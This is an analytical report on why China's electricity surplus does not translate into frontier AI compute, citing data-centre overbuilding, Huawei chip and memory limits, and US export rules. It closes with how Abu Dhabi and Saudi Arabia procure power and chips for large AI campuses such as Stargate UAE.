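The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that some data centres in western China use only 20% to 30% of their capacity, against an official goal of more than 60%. Beijing has since restated a 60% minimum and told cities not to build new large data centres if their existing ones run below 50%.

Competition between provinces caused much of this overbuilding. Ningxia planned to go from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025, according to Groenewegen-Lau. Shaanxi isn't one of the hubs, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Local governments offered cheap rent and tax breaks to attract projects, but richer cities such as Beijing and Shanghai gave the largest vouchers to customers who rent computing. Demand therefore stayed in the east while the data centres were built in the west. In 2025 President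 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and warned them against reckless investments that leave debts for their successors.

Guizhou, an early centre of the industry, is the usual example of those debts. The Strategist reports that the province hasn't made a profit on its data centres and partly attributes its weak finances to them. They can't be the main cause, because Guizhou was one of China's poorest provinces long before it had them, and it borrowed far more for roads and bridges.

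The Strategist also blames the distance from users in the east. Distance is a good explanation for online games or trading, but a weak one for language models, which take seconds to answer. Poor network links and a shortage of skilled staff are more convincing explanations.

It's hard to tell how common idle sites are. Data centres across China used about 121 TWh in 2025, based on Rystad Energy's figures. With 32 GW installed by the end of the year, average use would have been 43% of capacity, well below the usual 60% to 80%. But The Strategist puts data centres at 1.68% of national consumption, which would be about 174 TWh, or 62% of capacity, within that range. The evidence of waste is therefore strong for particular western sites but weak for the country as a whole.

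Demand has also grown since many of these sites opened. According to Global Neighbours' *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, daily use of AI models in China, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), rose more than a thousandfold between early 2024 and March 2026. This growth could fill some of the empty buildings, but many contain the wrong equipment. A manager in Yanggao, a rural county in Shanxi that calls itself a "computing county", told The Economist that less than 0.1% of the chips in its giant data centre can train AI models (*Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, 2026).

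Building early works much better for power lines, which still have decades of use left after five idle years, than for data centres, whose servers may be obsolete by then.

### Surplus in the west, shortages in the east

When a region produces more wind and solar power than its lines can carry or its customers can use, the grid operator tells some plants to reduce output, which is called curtailment. The Strategist reports curtailment rates above 30% in western China, but that can only describe the worst places, because official national rates for 2025 were in single digits. Even a 5% rate would have wasted about 120 TWh that year, roughly as much as all China's data centres used, according to Rystad Energy's figures.

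Data centres can absorb only part of this wasted power. Suppose a region wastes 1 GW of solar power for four hours around midday. A new 1 GW data centre would use those 4 GWh, but it would also need 20 GWh over the rest of the day. Coal plants would have to supply those 20 GWh unless the region had enough wind or storage. China had 136 GW of batteries and similar storage by the end of 2025, up 84% in a year, according to REN21, but most batteries run for only a few hours. Wood Mackenzie expects operators to move less urgent computing to hours when renewable power is plentiful, which would help more than just building in sunny places.

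Most data centres are still near Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says in Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that these cities struggle to supply enough power and have restricted new data centres. Grid operators balance supply and demand mainly within each province, so spare power in Inner Mongolia doesn't automatically flow to Shanghai. A province that needs electricity may still prefer its own coal plants, which employ local people and pay local taxes.

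In July 2026 the China Electricity Council, the power industry's federation, forecast that electricity supply would be sufficient nationally that year but tight in some regions in summer, as Zhitong Finance reports in *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. A developer who insists on a site in Shanghai can therefore face a shortage even though the country has a large surplus.

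### Why planners turned to markets

Fixed prices caused one of China's worst recent power shortages. In 2021 the price of coal rose sharply, but the regulated price of electricity hardly moved. Coal plants lost money on every unit they sold, so many cut output, and about twenty provinces rationed power. That October the government let the price of coal power move within a wider band and told industrial users to buy from the market.

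Wind and solar developers kept their guaranteed prices for longer. A solar plant earned the same price for electricity at noon, when the region might have far too much, as it did in the evening. Developers therefore built where the sun was strongest and land was cheap, whether or not the grid could use the power.

In February 2025 the government announced a new system for projects completed from that June, as Carbon Brief explains in *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*. Developers bid in each region for contracts that set a "strike price" for part of their output. If the strike price is 0.30 yuan and the market price is 0.20, the developer receives the 0.10 difference. If the market price is 0.35, it pays back 0.05. Developers have to sell the rest of their output without this protection. Strike prices have so far been much lower than the old guaranteed ones.

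Developers rushed to finish before the deadline. They added 93 GW of solar in May 2025 but only 7 GW that August. In the first half of 2026, solar additions were 66% lower than a year earlier, according to Mercom India's *China's Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%*.

Even after the slowdown, China is adding wind and solar at about the pace planners need. Carbon Brief's *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* reports that they want 2,800 GW by 2030, which requires about 190 GW a year. China had already added about 200 GW by the end of October 2026. The slowdown does make some forecasts look too high. Energy Connects cites one that China would add 3,400 GW of capacity of all types over five years, or 680 GW a year, more than twice the pace of 2026 so far.

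The reform should make power very cheap in sunny or windy hours, which suits data centre operators that can postpone training runs. Operators with a constant load have less certainty about their bills and would have to pay more when the sun sets. Planners have kept coal plants as backup for those hours. Since 2024 the plants have received a yearly payment for staying available, much like PJM's capacity payments, except that officials set the price.

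### Does planning explain the surplus?

In Roytburg's *AI experts return from China stunned* (2025), the energy analyst David Fishman credits long-term planning by technocrats for China's spare capacity. This explains the long-distance lines and the large reserve of coal plants well, since few private investors would pay for plants they expected to stand idle.

Planning explains the amount of wind and solar much less well. The government's earlier target was 1,200 GW by 2030, and China reached it six years early. If officials had decided how much to build, they would not have missed by that much. Solar construction then fell by two-thirds after a change in prices, as it might have in any market.

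*China clean energy innovation and the global clean energy transition* (Hove, 2026) describes a "weak central state" alongside industrial policy, skilled workers, entrepreneurs and dense clusters of suppliers. On this view, Beijing chose which industries to favour, and competition between companies and local governments drove much of their development. The same competition led to more data centres in western China than customers wanted.

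Domestic manufacturing speeds up construction in China. Wood Mackenzie reports that in China a transformer takes 48 weeks to arrive and a wind farm takes two years to build, compared with 143 weeks and five years in the United States. Central control over permits would not remove the American wait for transformers. But China's manufacturers are partly a result of state policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) attributes their dominance to massive state support and market distortions.

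Cheap loans also matter, because almost all the cost of a solar plant, a nuclear plant or a power line must be paid before it earns anything. A $1 billion project repaid over 25 years costs about $57 million a year at 3% interest and $86 million at 7%. At 3%, the owner could leave a third of the project's capacity unused and still have about the same loan cost per unit sold as at 7% with all of it in use.

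Rapid growth in demand is probably the most important cause. China's energy use quadrupled between 2000 and 2024, according to *China's Domestic Energy Challenges and Its Growing Influence over International Energy Markets* (Meidan, 2025). Industry, including construction, still uses 64% of the country's electricity, although services and households accounted for half of the growth in 2025. Power companies had to keep building even without demand from data centres, which kept their engineers, factories and construction crews busy.

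American history supports this explanation. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, electricity use in the United States doubled about every ten years, and private utilities with regulated monopolies built well ahead of demand without a national plan. When growth slowed after 1973, many had more plants under construction than they needed. They abandoned dozens of nuclear reactors, some after spending billions of dollars, and customers paid for part of the loss. Chinese state companies could face the same problem if demand stops growing by 5% a year.

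## If China has so much electricity, why does it have less frontier compute?

China has far more spare electricity than its AI chips can use. Yew and Wen suggest that its new power plants could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

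### The smaller of two limits

The computing capacity a country can use, *C*, is the smaller of what its chips provide and what its electricity can run:

$$C=\min\left(N,\ \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

*N* is the capacity of the country's chips in H100 equivalents (H100e), *P* is the power available for computing equipment, and *p* is the power that each H100e needs. The smaller of *N* and *P*/*p* limits how much computing the country can run. Better chips usually raise both, because they provide more computing per chip and per watt.

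China's data centres suggest that a shortage of chips limits its AI computing. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centres in China and expects 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. China therefore has over 40% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but has received only about a seventh as much AI computing. Many Chinese sites hold ordinary servers, which explains part of the difference. But the paper also reports that China has empty data centres despite a shortage of AI capacity, and that its builders routinely finish a 100 MW site in under twelve months.

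### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), the most detailed public study of a Chinese AI site, estimates the centre's computing capacity from satellite images, company documents and chip sales.

The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred each building's IT power from its cooling units, Epoch AI's usual method. They left out the northern zone because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

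They then looked for signs that these buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured ghost images around the cooling fans, which appear when something moves before the satellite has recorded every colour. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be operating.

A building with enough cooling may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76% to each building. This gives 170 MW of IT power for the three buildings.

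Satellite images can't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak performance of an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

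Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, which then had about 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the percentage to 5.5%. Even the top of the interval would be less than 10%. Horinger is still one of China's largest AI sites. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, one run by VNET in Ulanqab and one by Huawei in Wuhu.

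The table shows Epoch AI's timeline for the site. The last column divides IT power by computing capacity.

| Date | Buildings operating | Computing capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 | 2.1 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 | 2.1 |
| February 2028 (expected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 | 2.5 |

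The second building was almost complete in February 2025 but didn't seem to be fully operating until May 2026. The images can't show why, but a chip shortage is one possible reason. An electricity shortage is less likely because another building at the site had been running since June 2025.

The fifth building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kW per H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fill it with a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, which has about half the H100's peak performance. Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon for the 950 than for the 910C, probably because Chinese factories can make small pieces with fewer defects. The comparison slightly understates the 950's performance, because the chip can also do 4-bit arithmetic at twice its 8-bit speed. But by the usual measure, Horinger in 2028 would still have less than a tenth of the capacity that Colossus 2 has now.

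### Using more electricity to make up for weaker chips

Horinger needs 2.1 kW for each H100e, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kW. A Chinese site built like Horinger would therefore need 2.3 GW of IT power to provide 1.1 million H100e, compared with about 0.9 GW at an American site as efficient as Colossus 2.

Cooling and electrical losses would raise the Chinese site's total to about 2.8 GW. In 2025 China added 109 GW of generating capacity, excluding wind and solar, or about 2.8 GW every nine days. Huawei would need about fifteen months to make the site's chips at its 2026 production rate.

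Most of the extra power use comes from the chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the 910C uses 700 watts to perform 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's B200 uses 1,000 watts to perform 2,250 trillion, so the 910C needs about 2.1 times as much power for the same work.

Connecting the chips adds to the power use. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. Short copper wires can connect chips inside a rack, but fast links between racks need optical parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix draws about 560 kW, almost four times as much as Nvidia's rack, for about 1.7 times the computing. CloudMatrix therefore uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation, close to the difference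 between Horinger and Colossus 2.

Cheap and plentiful electricity makes Huawei's weaker chips practical to use, and Chinese companies can easily afford the extra power. If chips draw 71% of their rated power on average, electricity for Huawei chips with the computing capacity of one H100 would cost about $800 a year at Ulanqab's lowest price. A site as efficient as Colossus 2 would pay about $500 for the same capacity at the typical American price. The $300 difference is about 2% of what an H100 can earn in a year.

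Huawei plans to link far more chips, with systems of 8,192 due in late 2026 and 15,488 in 2027. At half an H100 each, 8,192 chips provide about 4,100 H100e, roughly as much as 23 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks of B300s. This comparison leaves out how fast the chips can exchange data. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed at the same time, but distant chips in Huawei's system must share links that may be congested.

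This matters less for some AI models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to only a few of its parts, and spreading those parts over thousands of chips creates mostly tiny messages. Good software could keep most of that traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to judge them.

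### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full study puts production at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the totals are 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the favourable end of the estimates.

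Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In an AI chip, processors do the calculations and memory supplies them with data. If the memory is too slow, the processors are idle much of the time. HBM is stacked in layers right beside the processors and linked to them by thousands of fine connections.

Nvidia buys its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM exports to China, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

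| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory, so it is best suited to processing a user's prompt and less useful for generating the answer. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

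The other problem is manufacturing. American and allied export controls prevent SMIC, the Chinese company that makes many of Huawei's processors, from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese company TSMC will fit into the same area of Nvidia's next chip.

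Huawei can partly make up for this by using larger pieces of silicon, but each piece is then more likely to contain a defect. A simple formula for the share of working pieces, *Y*, is:

$$Y=e^{-DA}$$

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the chip's area. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips will work at the same defect rate. A factory therefore has to discard a far larger share of its large AI chips than of its phone chips.

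More Chinese memory would solve only part of the problem. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's computing output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output is about 200 times larger. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times but its advantage in computing per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still make its output about 100 times larger.

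*China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire in December 2025 for the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. On those assumptions, Huawei's output would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire wanted the United States to keep its export controls, but chose assumptions that favoured Huawei. The 2025 figure was twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many chips.

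Comparisons in H100e probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in training. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C achieves about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, below the 76% its specifications suggest. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei chips but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. Huawei's chips compare better on memory speed, which often limits how fast a model can generate answers. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT would offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

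Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI investment is only 15% to 20% of the American level, even though it expects Chinese spending to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get enough chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) supports this explanation, reporting that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

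### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting them in foreign data centres. This was mostly legal until recently because US export rules covered the movement of chips, not their use over the internet, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Many companies trained their models in South-East Asia and then ran them in China on weaker chips, which were good enough for that purpose. In July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

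ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire production that year. These chips are in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which must supply the electricity, so China's surplus doesn't help.

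The US government restricted these rentals on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there.

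The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, less than 0.1% of the capacity that Chinese companies are thought to rent.

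Data centres that share work over a network count as one site. Sites already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners face a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. The effect of the government's rule will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether it can identify customers that hide their owners. If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose access to chips abroad without gaining any at home, and China will have even more electricity that its AI industry cannot use.

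### The largest Chinese clusters

Several recent projects suggest that Chinese companies can build large clusters with Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The cluster would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly the same as Horinger. It would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and TechNode notes that the schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek intends to use the chips only for inference.

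DeepSeek's full site could eventually use about a gigawatt, and Z.AI, another Chinese developer, reportedly has a site of about the same size. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, a gigawatt of IT power would run Huawei chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. Filling one such site would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 production.

The supercomputer maker Sugon had a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards running in Zhengzhou by August 2026. According to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for AI models if it were used for nothing else. If each card matched a 910C, the cluster would have about 76,000 H100e. Horinger, DeepSeek's planned cluster and the Sugon cluster would then total about 240,000 H100e, a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now.

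Chips are the main constraint on China in the AI race, while Li argues, perhaps correctly, that electricity is the main constraint on the United States.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, offers better evidence that Chinese chips can train large models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the company's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, DeepSeek's attempt failed partly because of problems that better software and engineering could solve. Even so, 50,000 chips as powerful as the 910C would provide only about 38,000 H100 equivalents.

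### When electricity would matter more for China

Electricity would start to matter if Chinese factories could make far more chips. If Huawei produced 23 million H100e a year, as much as Nvidia in 2026, the chips would need 58 GW at Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, including an extra fifth for cooling and electrical losses. That is more than half of the non-wind, non-solar capacity China added in 2025. At the 3.6 kW that Epoch AI's figures imply for the 950DT, with the same extra fifth, they would need about 99 GW, or nearly all of that capacity. China would then have to choose between AI and other users, or add capacity even faster.

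Chinese AI companies could run short of money before they run short of electricity. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all spent more cash than they brought in during the second quarter of 2026, even though chips were in short supply.

A change in American policy could make electricity matter much sooner. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which has about the same peak performance as the H100 but faster memory. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028. That would be more than three times Huawei's production in 2026. With servers, networking and cooling, 3 million H200s would need about 5 GW, and China adds that much generating capacity in under three weeks. Chinese companies could then start using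 the chips as soon as they had fitted out the buildings, while many American developers would still be waiting for a grid connection.

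## How do the Gulf states build, and what can stop them?

In the Gulf monarchies, a ruler can decide to build a gigawatt data centre, and companies that the state owns or controls then arrange the land, money and electricity. Hardly anyone inside the country can block the project. The main obstacles come from abroad. The US government decides how many advanced chips Gulf companies can buy, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

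### How Abu Dhabi buys electricity

Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates, each of which has its own ruler. Abu Dhabi's state power buyer, the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), forecasts demand, decides which plants the emirate needs, buys their output and tells them when to run. Lawyers at the firm King & Spalding argue that this arrangement lets Abu Dhabi respond unusually fast to demand from AI (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*).

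When EWEC puts a plant out to tender, the state usually keeps a majority stake and a foreign group takes the rest, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026). Because EWEC's long contract guarantees the plant's income, banks will lend most of the money at low interest. This helped the developers of the 2 GW Al Dhafra solar plant offer power at 1.32 US cents per kWh.

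Abu Dhabi began arranging power for AI before it announced its largest AI project. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (December 2024) reported plans for a gas plant and a solar plant to support the emirate's AI strategy. In April 2025, EWEC signed a 24-year contract for the 1 GW gas plant with TAQA, Abu Dhabi's main energy company. Zawya reports that the plant cost about 3.6 billion dirhams ($980 million) and that loans covered 85% of it, some from two Chinese state banks. TAQA therefore needed only about $150 million of its own money. An investor in PJM would struggle to borrow that much, because the capacity price there is known for just one year at a time.

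The state takes on the risk instead. EWEC has to pay for the plant until about 2051, although the first chips it powers will be obsolete within a few years. If the data centres don't come, other customers may eventually need the power, as in China.

Most Gulf countries don't let companies buy power directly from a generator over the public grid, so Amazon couldn't sign a contract for its data centres there like the one it has for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant. It would have to buy from the state supplier or, in Abu Dhabi, get a licence to generate its own.

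### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia uses a similar system with different companies.

| Role | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | G42 | Humain |
| State power buyer | EWEC | Saudi Power Procurement Company (SPPC) |
| Main power companies | TAQA and Masdar | Acwa and Saudi Electricity Company |
| State investors | Mubadala and MGX | Public Investment Fund (PIF) |
| Planned AI capacity | 5 GW on one campus, with no firm date | 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.4 GW by 2034 |

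The PIF, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, an AI company founded in May 2025. The fund must also deliver about 70% of the country's renewable energy target, mainly through the power company Acwa. It therefore backs both the country's largest AI developer and the company building much of its future power supply.

SPPC buys power under long contracts, while Saudi Electricity Company also hires contractors to build plants. In 2025 the two were preparing tenders for up to 9 GW of gas plants, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia prepares to tender 9GW of thermal capacity* (2025). Buying continued during the war with Iran. In April 2026 a second group of battery projects, with six sites of 500 MW each, followed SPPC's first tender.

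Humain's data centres are at an earlier stage than its plans suggest. A joint venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco was to start with 100 MW in 2026 and grow to as much as 1 GW by 2030. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and described its plans as on schedule. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW, or several times that if Humain borrowed most of the cost. Humain's overall 2030 target would cost about $72 billion.

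### The agreement behind Stargate UAE

The UAE's plans are easier to follow because they depend heavily on one project. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and President Trump unveiled a 5 GW campus (UAE Embassy, *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading the project, so the developer can easily get the government's attention.

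The campus's first project is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site for OpenAI. G42's subsidiary Khazna is building it, and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners.

The United States had restricted chip exports to the UAE because of its close ties to China. To gain access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own (IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, 2025).

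### Where the power will come from

Abu Dhabi plans to power AI with both TAQA's gas plant and a solar project. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, is building 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW. The UAE's president attended the project's launch in January 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae (2025).

Supplying a constant 1 GW takes 24 GWh a day, so the panels would have to average 19% of their rated power, or slightly more with battery losses, which is realistic in a desert. Full batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours, enough for a winter night but not for several dusty or cloudy days. MEED reports that the gas plant is meant as backup for the solar project, so on the worst days the two plants together can be relied on for about 1 GW rather than 2 GW. Stargate UAE will need more than that once its cooling is included, so it will also have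 to draw on the wider grid.

MEES, an energy publication, reports that both plants are due to start in 2027. The first data centre buildings will therefore have to rely on existing plants, which include four nuclear reactors with a total capacity of 5.6 GW.

The UAE used 173 TWh of electricity in 2025. A 5 GW campus running all year would use 44 TWh, about a quarter of that, which matches the estimate in Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. That would strain almost any grid, but EWEC is also buying power on a large scale. In April 2026 it was considering bids for three gas plants totalling 7.3 GW, according to MEED's *Large-scale IPPs drive UAE power market* (2026).

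Wood Mackenzie, cited by Chambers, expects much slower growth in demand, with UAE data centres using just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. On Epoch AI's usual assumptions, Stargate UAE alone would use about 7 TWh a year at 1 GW of IT power. The forecast therefore makes sense only if much of that first gigawatt is still idle or unbuilt in 2030.

### American permission

In November 2025 the US government approved the first large chip purchases by G42 and Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The first batch had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to a UAE embassy statement quoted in Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

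The November licence allowed fewer chips than the first two Stargate UAE buildings would have power for. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that these buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s and have 200 MW of IT power. Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300, has about 2.5 times the H100's peak performance. If the licence counts single processors, the 35,000 it allows are equivalent to about 88,000 H100s and would use about 70 MW. If it counts each GB300 as a module with two processors, they would use about 140 MW.

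Epoch AI also cites reported agreements that would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That many B300s would almost exactly fill the first two buildings. But Epoch AI expects the site to reach 2.02 million H100e by January 2028, an increase of nearly 1.8 million in about a year. For 100,000 chips to supply that increase, each would need to be about seven times as powerful as a B300. The schedule therefore probably depends on the United States allowing far more exports.

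Saudi Arabia has a larger gap between its plans and its first approval. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes a partnership in which Nvidia would supply Humain with up to 600,000 chips. The November licence covered about 6% of that maximum, and neither the Saudi energy ministry nor the PIF can approve the rest.

### What had opened by December 2026

Builders began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025. By November two buildings were partly complete, and satellite images showed no clear sign of others. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment fund Mubadala, promised that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). By June 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

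On 8 December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that both buildings were complete. That was about ten weeks after the end of the promised quarter, a short delay for a project in a country under missile attack for part of the year. Finished buildings can still lack working chips, and Epoch AI listed the site's computing capacity as zero when it last updated its page on 23 November.

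If the site reaches 253,000 H100e, it will have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's current capacity. Its expected 2.02 million H100e in January 2028 would be just over half of the 3.7 million that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in the United States by then.

The January 2028 date looks optimistic. The site needs eight more buildings of 100 MW each, and the first two took about eighteen months. Builders would have had to start the others by about July 2026 to finish on time. Epoch AI's forecast also relies on an image taken in November 2025, before the war.

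State control doesn't prevent ordinary construction delays either. Khazna's similar 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman ran more than a year late and was only about to open in December 2026.

### Heat, gas and foreign workers

Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf is an especially good place for data centres. It cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, who notes that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, the environment is difficult and the local workforce is small.

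The price is higher than the 1.32 cents in Abu Dhabi's record-low solar contracts because those contracts cover only daytime power at the solar plant. A data centre also pays for power at night, which needs batteries or gas, and for the grid that delivers it. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's total cost, and the Carnegie model still ranks the UAE first among ten countries.

Heat raises both the amount of electricity a site needs and its cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that a Texas site with 1.4 GW of IT power needs about 2 GW in total because of hot summers and closed-loop cooling. At the same ratio, Stargate UAE would need about 1.4 GW in total, and summers in Abu Dhabi are hotter than in most of Texas. Evaporative cooling would reduce the total, but it needs fresh water, which the UAE gets largely by desalinating seawater. The site's demand for cooling power would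 also peak on the same afternoons as demand from the country's air conditioners.

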